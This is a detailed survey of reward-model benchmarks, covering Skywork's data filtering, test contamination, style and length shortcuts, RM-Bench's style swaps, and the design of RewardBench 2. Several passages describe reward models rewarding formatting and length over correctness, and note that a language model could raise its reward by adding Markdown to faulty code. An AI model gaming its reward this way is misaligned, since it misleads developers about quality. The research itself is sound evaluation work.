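Skywork AI described its method in October 2024 in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The company started with about 378,000 preference pairs from seven public data sets and kept roughly 80,000. About 93% of the original pairs came from Magpie, a family of data sets in which Llama models write both the user's request and the answers. ArmoRM had scored five answers to each Magpie request, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair.

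The researchers ranked the Magpie pairs by the average of ArmoRM's scores for the two answers. They noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers by the smallest Llama model above those by much larger ones, so they subtracted 0.1 from the smallest model's scores and 0.05 from those of one of the larger models. They then took the top 30% of the pairs in mathematics and in code and the top 10% of everything else. Half of the selected pairs were about mathematics.

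For safety they used WildGuardMix, which contains refusals and compliant answers to harmful and harmless prompts. An early version of their model already did well on the straightforward prompts, so they left those out and used the adversarial ones, which disguise the intent of the request. Adding all the adversarial pairs reduced the model's general accuracy more than it improved safety. They then kept only the pairs that the early version had already ranked correctly, which raised the safety scores with almost no loss elsewhere.

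Comparing models trained from the same base shows the value of this selection most clearly. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B separately on Preference 700K (a widely used mixture of older data sets), their own 378,000 pairs, and the final 80,000.

| Training data for Gemma 2 27B | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 93.4 | 88.1 |
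| Unfiltered 378K | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
| Filtered 80K | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |

Of the 5.7-point gain, 4.5 points came with the change of sources, before any filtering. Filtering added the other 1.2 points and made training much cheaper. The researchers nevertheless present the result as evidence that quality matters more than quantity. As on the leaderboard as a whole, Chat Hard accounted for most of the rise (4.9 points), and Chat fell.

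The finished Skywork model was the only one in their comparison to score above 90 on Chat Hard. The highest score from another developer's model was 87.1, by Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has more than twelve times as many parameters. The Skywork model led ArmoRM by 3.0 points overall. Its higher Chat Hard score contributed 3.7 points, which were partly offset by slightly lower scores in the other three categories.

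### A ranking decided by Chat

A category near its ceiling can still determine which method ranks first. Liu and colleagues trained the same Gemma model with eight loss functions, including the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Focal loss gives more weight to pairs that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong. The temperature-adjusted version divides the score difference by a constant before computing the probability. The cross-entropy version raises the score of each chosen answer and lowers the score of each rejected answer, without comparing the two.

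| Penalty | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| Temperature-adjusted | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 | 93.7 |
| Focal | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty for near-ties | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 93.4 |
| Hinge | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 | 93.3 |
| Tempered log | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 | 92.9 |
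| Margin mean squared error | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 87.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the Bradley-Terry loss works best overall. It leads the temperature-adjusted and focal versions by 1.5 points in Chat, or about five pairs, but both match or beat it in every other category. Without Chat, it would drop to fourth place. A lead of five pairs is weak evidence for preferring one loss function to another.

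The cross-entropy model shows a much larger gap, with about 75 more Chat pairs wrong than the Bradley-Terry model. Yet it had the highest Safety score of the eight models and scored slightly higher on Chat Hard than the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron.

### Overlap between training data and test

After Skywork's models reached the top of RewardBench, their training data was found to share prompts with the benchmark. *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, a note by RewardBench's lead author, Nathan Lambert, reports a search for runs of seven or more words that appear in both a benchmark prompt and a Skywork training prompt. The search found such overlaps in 673 of the 2,985 benchmark prompts.

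The benchmark prompts probably entered the training data indirectly. Most of the matches came from Magpie Ultra, whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B generated. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts, and that the model reproduced them when asked to invent user requests. Some benchmark prompts had originally come from popular training sets such as Alpaca, by way of LLMBar. The leaderboard has since flagged models known to have used the data.

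| Category | Prompts with a match | Share of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 41 | 9% |
| Safety | 65 | 9% |
| Reasoning | 530 | 37% |

These matches cannot explain most of Skywork's success. They are concentrated in Reasoning, where Skywork scored below ArmoRM. On Chat Hard, Skywork got about 67 more pairs right than ArmoRM. Even if ArmoRM had failed on all 41 matching prompts and Skywork had solved them only because of the overlap, Skywork would still lead by about 26 pairs. A matching prompt also does not show which of RewardBench's two answers is better.

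Comparison with other data sets supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues ran a version of the search on Preference 700K and found matches for 800 benchmark prompts, more than in their own data. Yet the Gemma model trained on Preference 700K scored 5.7 points lower than the one trained on their data.

The researchers also removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and trained again. The 27-billion-parameter model rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the 8-billion-parameter model from 92.5 to 93.1. The larger model gained 2.0 points in Reasoning, where most of the overlap had been, and lost 1.5 on Chat Hard. If the matching pairs had inflated the scores, removing them should have lowered the results. However, the researchers used a small validation set to decide when to stop the new training runs, so the data may not have been the only change. The cleaned data also still matched 460 benchmark prompts,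 though they report that removing every remaining match made almost no difference.

A developer who tries many mixtures of data and keeps the one with the best RewardBench score will gradually overfit to the test, even if no sentence appears in both the data and the test. After releasing their models, Liu and colleagues inspected the data by hand, filtered it with several language models and trained on the remaining 66,000 pairs. The large model then scored 96.3 and the small one 94.9. Adding 20,000 Magpie pairs that they had earlier discarded raised the scores to 96.8 and 95.5. They did not release these models because they could not tell whether the scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal, and they wanted to test the models in RLHF first.

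Training for the first open model above 95 also started from Skywork's cleaned data. Yang, Qu and Tan (2024), in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, had GPT-4o grade how much better each chosen answer was than the rejected one, then gave pairs with a large difference up to ten times as much weight in training as pairs with a slight one. Two models trained this way scored 94.3 and 94.4, and merging them with equal weight produced the model that scored 95.1. Four of the other nine models in the top ten that December were Skywork's own, so the top of the leaderboard had come to depend heavily on one company's choice of data.

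Scores kept rising in 2025. By September, ArmoRM had fallen to 24th place, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). The largest jump came in July, when a second Skywork series, trained on up to 40 million pairs, raised the top score from 95.1 to 97.8. Zhilin Wang, the first author of the NVIDIA work described above, doubted that gains of this size were genuine in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025). Skywork had not released the new data, so Wang looked for indirect evidence in another benchmark, JudgeBench.

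The questions in one part of JudgeBench include an instruction to repeat the letter of the multiple-choice answer five times. Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, which should make no difference to a reward model that recognises the correct answer. Accuracy fell by between 4.6 and 5.9 points for four Skywork models, but by 13.6 points, from 80.5 to 66.9, for the model trained on 40 million pairs. That model went from well ahead of the version trained on less data to behind it. The result shows that a reward model can learn a benchmark's format along with the skill the benchmark is meant to test. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 154 questions, and the test covers only JudgeBench, so it does not show that the 97.8 on RewardBench is inflated.

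### Reporting only Chat Hard

With three categories close to the ceiling, some researchers stopped reporting them. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026; first released in April 2025), for example, gives only the Chat Hard score for RewardBench because results in the other categories were "nearly saturated".

CHARM corrects reward models that overrate the answers of particular language models. It uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, which are based on people's votes between the answers of two anonymous models. The ratings imply how often one model should beat another. If a reward model prefers the overrated model more often than that, Zhu and colleagues shift the scores of that model's answers by a constant so that its win rate matches the ratings. They then relabel the pairs using the adjusted scores and train the reward model on them.

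On Chat Hard, four of the five reward models trained with the correction improved. Three gained 0.4 to 0.6 points, equivalent to two or three test pairs. The fourth, RM-Mistral-7B, gained 4.6 points, from 60.5 to 65.1, but training on the same data without the correction also raised its score by 2.0 points.

Leaving out the Chat scores is reasonable. Improving them can raise the mean of almost any strong model by less than a point, and readers learn little from a column in which every entry is about 97. Zhu and colleagues also report every category of RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, so readers can look for side effects there. Safety fell for four of the five models, but by no more than 0.4 points.

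However, the reason they give fits the top of the leaderboard better than the models they tested. Lambert and colleagues had measured RM-Mistral-7B at 87.1 on Safety and 77.0 on Reasoning. Perfect scores in these two categories would have added 9.0 points to its mean, nearly as much as the 9.9 still available from Chat Hard. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, another of the five models, scored 87.8 on Safety and 86.4 on Reasoning. Chat was the only omitted category in which both models were close to the ceiling.

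Chat scores can still fall, even though they have little room to rise. If Liu and colleagues had reported only Chat Hard, their cross-entropy model would have looked about as good as Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and readers would not have known that it got a quarter of the easy pairs wrong. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a less extreme case, a reward model for text and images built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. The new model scored 87.5 on Chat Hard, against 63.8 for the original model, but 90.0 on Chat, against 94.3. The gain is much larger than the loss, and the mean rose by 8 points, but a net of about 15 easy pairs went from right to wrong.

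It would have been natural to check whether CHARM reduced accuracy in Chat. The method lowers the scores of a model that had been trained on preferences, and many of the chosen answers in Chat come from models trained in a similar way. If the correction went too far, accuracy on those pairs would probably have fallen. The check would have taken 358 more comparisons for each reward model.

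## Why some pairs are easy: style, length and other shortcuts

A reward model can score high on RewardBench's Chat pairs just by preferring polished writing, because the stronger language model usually wrote the chosen answer. Length, formatting and authorship (as with the two Tulu models) can serve as shortcuts in the same way. When such a feature correlates with the label, a high score does not show that the reward model judged what the category is named for.

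Reward models learn these shortcuts from their training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements showing that annotators chose the longer answer 56 to 63% of the time in open preference data sets. They may have good reasons to, since longer answers often contain more. But reward models trained on such data turn this mild preference into a strong link between length and score.

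### Mathematics pairs that differ in more than mathematics

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, people wrote the correct reference solutions and GPT-4 wrote the faulty ones. People often skip steps that they can do in their heads, so Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* that the two kinds of solution look different regardless of whether the mathematics is right. The correct solutions consistently have fewer steps, as *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also notes. In a follow-up, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 218.9 tokens for human solutions and 407.1 for machine-written ones.

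The format of the final answer shows which solution was chosen. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that every chosen solution puts its answer in a box, while every rejected solution puts it under the heading "# Answer". A one-line program that looks for the box would get all 447 pairs right. When the researchers swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%.

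Kim and colleagues had by then rebuilt the test as RewardMATH, which has 483 problems, each with one correct and nine incorrect solutions. GPT-4 rewrote the human solutions to resemble machine-written ones. The incorrect solutions come from a pool of 14 models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). A reward model gets a problem right only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others, so random guessing gets 10% of problems right. *AceMath* (2024) lists scores on both tests, some of them copied from Kim and colleagues.

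| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 22.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 72.5 | 26.0 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 68.5 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1 | 68.9 |

The stricter format explains little of ArmoRM's fall from 98.7% to 20.5%. ArmoRM got 1.3% of the RewardBench pairs wrong. At that error rate in each of the nine comparisons, it would have failed at most 11.7% of the problems and scored at least 88%. The rest of the drop must come from the solutions themselves. Kim and colleagues later built mathematics pairs in sixteen ways and found that large differences in length or number of steps make high scores easier to get.

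The ranking also changed. The 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model scored 95.1% in mathematics on RewardBench, which looked suspicious. On RewardMATH it scored lower than a Beaver model that had come last on RewardBench.

RewardBench's pairs also seem to have lowered the scores of some good judges. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, which scores a solution step by step, got only 78.5% of the pairs right, yet it scored more than twice as high as ArmoRM on RewardMATH. *AceMath* suggests that the human solutions lack the steps this model expects. The same might be true of GPT-4o, although its low RewardMATH score could have another cause. Most language models that Kim and colleagues asked to rate solutions one at a time gave them all the same rating, and a tie counts as a failure.

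Matching style does not remove every shortcut. According to *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), reward models rank solutions much the same way when the question is removed, although a question that does not fit the solution affects their output strongly. They seem to rely heavily on whether a solution is internally coherent.

### The same content in three styles

*RM-Bench*, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) at Fudan and Tsinghua universities, includes style in what it measures. In one example, a reward model gave a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Changing one word, so that the cat illustrated quantum entanglement instead of superposition, made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised the score to 4.66.

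The benchmark has four domains.

| Domain | Items | Source of prompts | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | AlpacaEval, factual questions only | GPT-4o's answer | the same answer with factual errors inserted |
| Math | 529 | MATH competition problems | correct solution by GPT-4o | incorrect solution by GPT-4o |
| Code | 228 | HumanEvalPack | GPT-4o program that passes the tests | GPT-4o program that fails |
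| Safety, should respond | 157 | XSTest | GPT-4o's helpful answer | refusal by GPT-4o under overcautious instructions |
| Safety, should refuse | 284 | XSTest, Do Not Answer and Ai2's refusal data | GPT-4o's refusal | harmful answer by an uncensored Llama model |

In Chat, Math and Code, the same model wrote both answers in each pair, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising a stronger model's writing. For Chat, the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert the errors. Human annotators then checked the results.

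GPT-4o's answers are normally detailed and use Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the Markdown from each answer to make a second version, then summarise that to make a concise third. Correct Chat answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 in the concise version. The differences are much smaller in Code, where the averages are 664, 628 and 503.

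Every version of the chosen answer meets every version of the rejected one, which makes nine comparisons per item. Let $a_{ij}$ be the accuracy when the chosen answer has style $i$ and the rejected answer has style $j$, where 1 is concise, 2 is detailed plain text and 3 is detailed with Markdown. The three difficulty levels are then

$$\text{Easy}=\frac{a_{21}+a_{31}+a_{32}}{3},\qquad \text{Normal}=\frac{a_{11}+a_{22}+a_{33}}{3},\qquad \text{Hard}=\frac{a_{12}+a_{13}+a_{23}}{3}$$

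In the Easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. In the Normal comparisons the two answers have the same style, and in the Hard comparisons the wrong answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one. Each domain's score is the average over all nine comparisons, and the overall score is the mean of the four domain scores.

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models on their benchmark. The best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1, with 95.7 in Safety, 69.5 in Chat, 60.6 in Math and 54.5 in Code. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which had scored 93.6 on RewardBench's Reasoning category, scored 59.8 in Math and 59.4 in Code. Both benchmarks take their math and code problems from the same sources, so the difference must come mostly from the answers.

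Safety remained easy because one answer refuses and the other complies. Nemotron returns separate scores for correctness and verbosity, which in principle should keep style out of the correctness score. In plots of these scores, the chosen and rejected answers were clearly apart only in Safety. They overlapped heavily in Math and Code.

### What a score below chance reveals

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, one of the leaders on RewardBench in late 2024, scored 88.9 on Easy, 71.9 on Normal and 42.1 on Hard. Skywork's own researchers reported these scores in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

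A score clearly below 50% means that a model systematically chose the wrong answer. The Skywork model scored 71.9 on Normal, so it could often tell which answer was correct when the styles matched. On Hard, its preference for longer and more formatted answers frequently outweighed that judgement.

The Easy and Hard comparisons use the same contents with the styles swapped, so the 46.8-point gap between them means that swapping styles changed the verdict in at least 46.8% of cases. If a richer style always raises an answer's score, the model was right regardless of style in about 42% of cases and wrong regardless of style in about 11%, and its verdict depended on style in the remaining 47%.

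The model's average of 67.6 shows none of this. Two other models in the RM-Bench results have almost identical averages but opposite faults. BTRM-Qwen2-7B averaged 64.9, with 90.7 on Easy and 34.5 on Hard. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct averaged 64.8, with 57.5 on Easy and 69.4 on Hard, so it did better when the correct answer was the plainer one.

An average near 50% can also come from a model that isn't guessing. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 54.5 in Code, but it scored 30.7 on the Hard comparisons and averaged about 66 on the other two levels. If a developer used this model in training, a language model could raise its reward by adding explanation and Markdown to faulty programs.

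### How the difficulty gave way

Scores on Hard rose quickly in 2025. The table also includes a September 2026 experiment, discussed below, that reduced the preference for style without adding data.

| Reward model | Hard | Normal | Easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 42.1 | 71.9 | 88.9 | 67.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 54.0 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.1 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 82.6 |
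| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 92.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 93.5 | 96.9 | 97.6 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 42.4 | 70.6 | 87.6 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted for 3 targets | 56.6 | 69.1 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted for 15 targets | 52.6 | 71.2 | 82.0 | 68.6 |

Swapping the styles changed accuracy by only 10.5 points for the main 8-billion-parameter model in Skywork's second series, from July 2025, and by 4.1 points for the experimental 40M version. Normal accuracy also rose to at least 95%, so these models had become much better at judging content as well as less sensitive to style.

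Skywork's researchers credit the training data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and checked them in two stages. In the first stage, human annotators labelled a small share. They had to look up factual claims and have code run, and they could consult search engines and language models, but they made the final decision. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt.

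The researchers trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-labelled ones and searched the unlabelled data for similar pairs, favouring those that resembled its mistakes. For each pair the model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar ones. For each pair it got right, they retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct choice. A correct choice with a probability of 60% brought in four new pairs, and one with 90% brought in one. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

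The second stage involved no human labelling. The best reward model so far checked the existing labels, and language models decided the cases where it disagreed. Another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, also checked the labels. In all, 26 million pairs passed. The 40M version also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

Human checking mattered more than the amount of data. In an early version of the pipeline, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4, while annotators who followed the full procedure raised it to 74.2. People who look up facts and test code are probably less likely to choose an answer by its appearance. The choice of model also mattered. The Qwen3 model trained on the same 26 million pairs scored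 16 points lower on Hard than the Llama model of the same size.

The 40M version also calls for some caution, because it lost much of its accuracy on JudgeBench when Zhilin Wang removed an irrelevant formatting instruction. RM-Bench takes its prompts from widely used public data, and a similar test there would help show how much of the 93.5 on Hard depends on the benchmark's format.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet took a different approach in September 2026. They trained Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's cleaned data from 2024, and the resulting model had the familiar profile of high Easy and low Hard scores. They then estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's loss (its training penalty) on RM-Bench's three levels. The estimate for level $i$ and training pair $j$ is

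$$\chi_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L\right]$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on that level, $\ell_j$ the loss on the training pair and $L$ the average training loss. The covariance is taken over many slightly altered copies of the trained model. If the copies that do well on a training pair also tend to do well on Hard, then more weight on that pair should improve Hard accuracy. The researchers calculated weights that should make the model better on Hard and worse on Easy, and trained it again.

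Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, while Normal accuracy changed by only 1.5. The model had lost much of its preference for style, but it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average moved by only 0.4 points, so these shifts would not have been visible from the average alone. SteerRM, another method in the comparison, works on a finished reward model without retraining it. On a Llama-based model, it also raised Hard accuracy (by 10.3 points) and lowered Easy accuracy (by 5.5).

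The weights came from losses on RM-Bench, so the gain there is not an independent test. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. A finer version, with separate targets for each level in five domains, raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

Scores have approached the ceiling at different rates across RM-Bench's domains, as they did on RewardBench, so an improvement that is easy to see in Math and Code can be almost invisible in Safety. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a generative judge that reasons at length only when its quick answers disagree. Between the versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, its RM-Bench score rose from 66.8 to 80.0 in Math and from 54.4 to 66.5 in Code, but only from 92.9 to 94.2 in Safety.

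### Rewording the items

Wu and colleagues made 28 kinds of superficial change to RewardBench's pairs, none of which should affect which answer is better. Some are mechanical, such as putting quotation marks around the text. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors and paraphrases, and some apply to only one kind of item, such as renaming the variables in a Python program. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, and under some changes models fell below chance. The classifier with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

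The researchers also trained two reward models on the same data and compared them by category. One was trained normally, while the other was also penalized whenever it gave different scores to an answer and its paraphrase.

| Category | Ordinary: original | Ordinary: altered | Loss from paraphrase alone | With penalty: original | With penalty: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
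| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The overall losses are large partly because some changes are deliberately misleading. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one. Paraphrasing is closer to ordinary use, but it still raised the error rate in Chat from 6.4% to 11.4%. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so some may have changed the meaning and contributed to that increase.

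The penalty lowered the original score in all four categories, but it raised the score on altered pairs in every category except Safety. A developer who compared only RewardBench scores would have kept the model without the penalty, which was less robust to the alterations overall.

A reward model can grade consistently when a solution is reworded and still miss bad reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (ICML 2026) examines reward models that grade mathematical solutions step by step. Rewording a correct solution barely changed its grade, but the models often missed deliberately corrupted reasoning.

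### Selecting items that models get wrong

Another way to make a benchmark harder is to let some models try the candidate items first and drop those they find easy. How much this helps depends on whether other models make the same mistakes. Suppose that a filter model and a new model each get a share $e$ of the candidates wrong, and that their errors have correlation $\rho$. If the developers keep only the items that the filter model got wrong, the new model's error rate on them is

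$$e + \rho(1-e)$$

If the new model has an error rate of 30% and its mistakes are independent of the filter model's, it still gets 30% of the remaining pairs wrong, so the test is no harder for it. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, it gets 58% wrong. The filter model gets every remaining pair wrong if it repeats its earlier choices.

Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a milder filter to build *Agent-RewardBench*. The benchmark tests whether models that handle text and images can judge the individual steps of an agent, a system that carries out tasks such as using a website or planning a trip. They drew ten candidate pairs for each prompt and had three small models, Pixtral-12B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL2-8B, judge each pair in both orders. They kept the pairs of medium or high difficulty for these models. Human reviewers then removed faulty pairs, leaving 1,136.

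In the planning category, the three filter models scored 31.8, 45.7 and 45.3, all below chance and the lowest of the twelve models tested. Three other small models, not used for filtering, scored between 47.8 and 51.8. GPT-4o scored 73.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 71.2. Filtering probably lowered the filter models' scores more than the other models' scores, so comparing Pixtral with another small model on planning would be unfair. This pattern does not appear in the perception category, where Pixtral scored 63.1 and GPT-4o mini 54.5. Scores on the unfiltered candidates would show how much harder the selection made the test for GPT-4o and Claude.

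The adversarial LLMBar pairs in Chat Hard, which were selected to be hard for judges based on ChatGPT, are further evidence of this. On the Neighbor subset, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell far below chance, while GPT-4 and ArmoRM stayed above it. Some of the difficulty predates the filtering, because the rejected answers were designed to mislead.

Leading reward models are often closely related, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. The weights that Wang, Donoway and Murfet computed for Gemma 2 9B also reduced the style preference of the 2- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, but they worked only partly for Llama 3.1 8B. A benchmark filtered with closely related models could be very hard for most models on the leaderboard but noticeably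 easier for a new model with a different base and different training data, even if that model were no better at judging answers.

RM-Bench did not select items based on reward models' errors. However, its Math and Code items include only problems for which GPT-4o produced both a correct and an incorrect answer, which excludes problems it always solved. This seems to have put GPT-4o at little disadvantage as a judge, since it averaged 73.1 on the whole benchmark, against 74.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Hard level is harder because it swaps the styles of the chosen and rejected responses, so a reward model from any family will lose accuracy there if it prefers length or formatting.

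## RewardBench 2 and the return of the ceiling in two of its six categories

RM-Bench and RewardMATH made testing harder by pairing well-known prompts with new answers. RewardBench 2, which Ai2 released in June 2025, replaced most of the prompts as well. (The ICLR 2026 website lists it as *RewardEval*.) Malik and colleagues wanted a test that again left the leading models room to improve, and scores did fall by about 20 points on average. In two of the six categories, though, most of the leading models were already above 90%.

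### New prompts and three wrong answers

Most RewardBench prompts came from public tests, and some turned up in training data. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions that real users asked a chatbot, collected with their consent by the WildChat project. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of language models and narrowed about 3,000 candidates to 1,865.

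Outside the Ties category, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model must give the correct answer the highest score.

| Category | Prompts | Correct answer | Wrong answers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | accurate | contain factual errors | two language models must agree |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | obeys an added constraint | break the constraint | a program, then people |
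| Math | 183 | right result | wrong result | majority vote among models, then people |
| Safety | 450 | does not comply with the request | comply with it | GPT-4o with written rules, then people |
| Focus | 495 | answers the prompt | answer a slightly different prompt | people check the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | any of several correct answers | several incorrect answers | people |

The answers come from 20 language models and, in some cases, from people. This variety matters because reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. Malik and colleagues found this bias when they compared rankings of eight models' answers to 977 prompts.

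The researchers created some of the errors in Factuality by telling a model to make subtle mistakes, such as saying that cricket has a "bat-smacking bonus". Models made the other errors unprompted, and these were harder for reward models to detect. Using only unprompted errors would have left too few items, so the researchers included both kinds. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. The researchers discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total.

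For Precise Instruction Following, RewardBench 2 added a constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter u. All four answers to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise a judge might have to choose between a poor answer that obeys the constraint and an excellent one that breaks it, and it isn't obvious which should win. For the same reason, RewardBench 2 dropped constraints that ruined the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

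In Math, an answer can be wrong because of a single step. One item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and a wrong answer is that it is obtuse because 80° is more than 90°.

Wrong answers in Safety and Focus are easier to recognise. In a Safety example, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct answer refuses while the other three give instructions. In a Focus example, a user asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers discuss its later effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. Focus follows the method of LLMBar, the source of most of RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs. A language model alters the prompt slightly, and answers to the altered versions become the wrong answers. Unlike LLMBar's developers, Malik and colleagues did not filter out easy items.

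RewardBench 2's Safety category also lacks a check for excessive refusal. According to the published description, the correct answer is always the one that does not comply, so a reward model that always prefers refusals would do very well. RewardBench tested for this with 250 harmless questions that contained alarming words.

### Questions with several right answers

The Ties category tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally correct answers, such as the seven colors that answer "Name a color of the rainbow". If the reward model scored "red" far above "green", a language model trained with it might learn to say only "red". Prompts in this category can have more than 20 answers each, according to a copy of the benchmark's documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

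The Ties score is a weighted combination of two tests. Let $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores that a reward model gives to correct answers, and $w_{\max}$ its highest score for an incorrect one. The tests are

$$c_{\min} > w_{\max} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_{\min}-w_{\max} > c_{\max}-c_{\min}$$

The first test requires every correct answer to score higher than every incorrect one. The second requires the gap between correct and incorrect answers to be wider than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" scores of 6 and 5, and the incorrect answer "grey" a 3. The gap is 2 and the spread is 1, so the model passes both tests. If "green" gets 3.5 instead, the model still passes the first test but fails the second, because the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the spread grows to 2.5.

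Ties is the only category where the score depends on how far correct answers outscore incorrect ones, as well as on their order. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six categories.

### What four answers do to a score

A reward model that scores the right answer above a single wrong one 90% of the time will get fewer than 90% of four-answer items right, because it has to score the right answer above all three wrong ones. If the comparisons were independent, it would get $0.9^3$, or 73%, and a model with 97% pairwise accuracy would get 91%. The difference between the two models would grow from 7 points to 18, which is one advantage of the format.

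The comparisons are not independent, however, because all three involve the score of the same correct answer. Random scores show this most clearly. Three coin flips all come up heads 12.5% of the time, but a model that scores at random puts the correct answer first 25% of the time, since each of the four answers is equally likely to come out on top. The correct answer beats the first wrong one with probability 1/2. Having won once, it probably has a fairly high score, so it beats the second with probability 2/3 and then the third with probability 3/4:

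$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac34=\frac14$$

In the same way, a correct answer with an unusually low score tends to lose to several wrong answers together. The errors are therefore concentrated on fewer items, and the model gets more items right than it would if the comparisons were independent. The size of the difference depends on how the scores are distributed. The table shows the two extremes and one plausible case, in which the scores of correct and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread. For a given number of lost comparisons, the model gets the fewest items right if it loses only one comparison on each item it fails, and the most if it loses all three.

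| Pairwise accuracy | Lowest possible | Independent comparisons | Normally distributed scores | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 73% | 78% | 90% |
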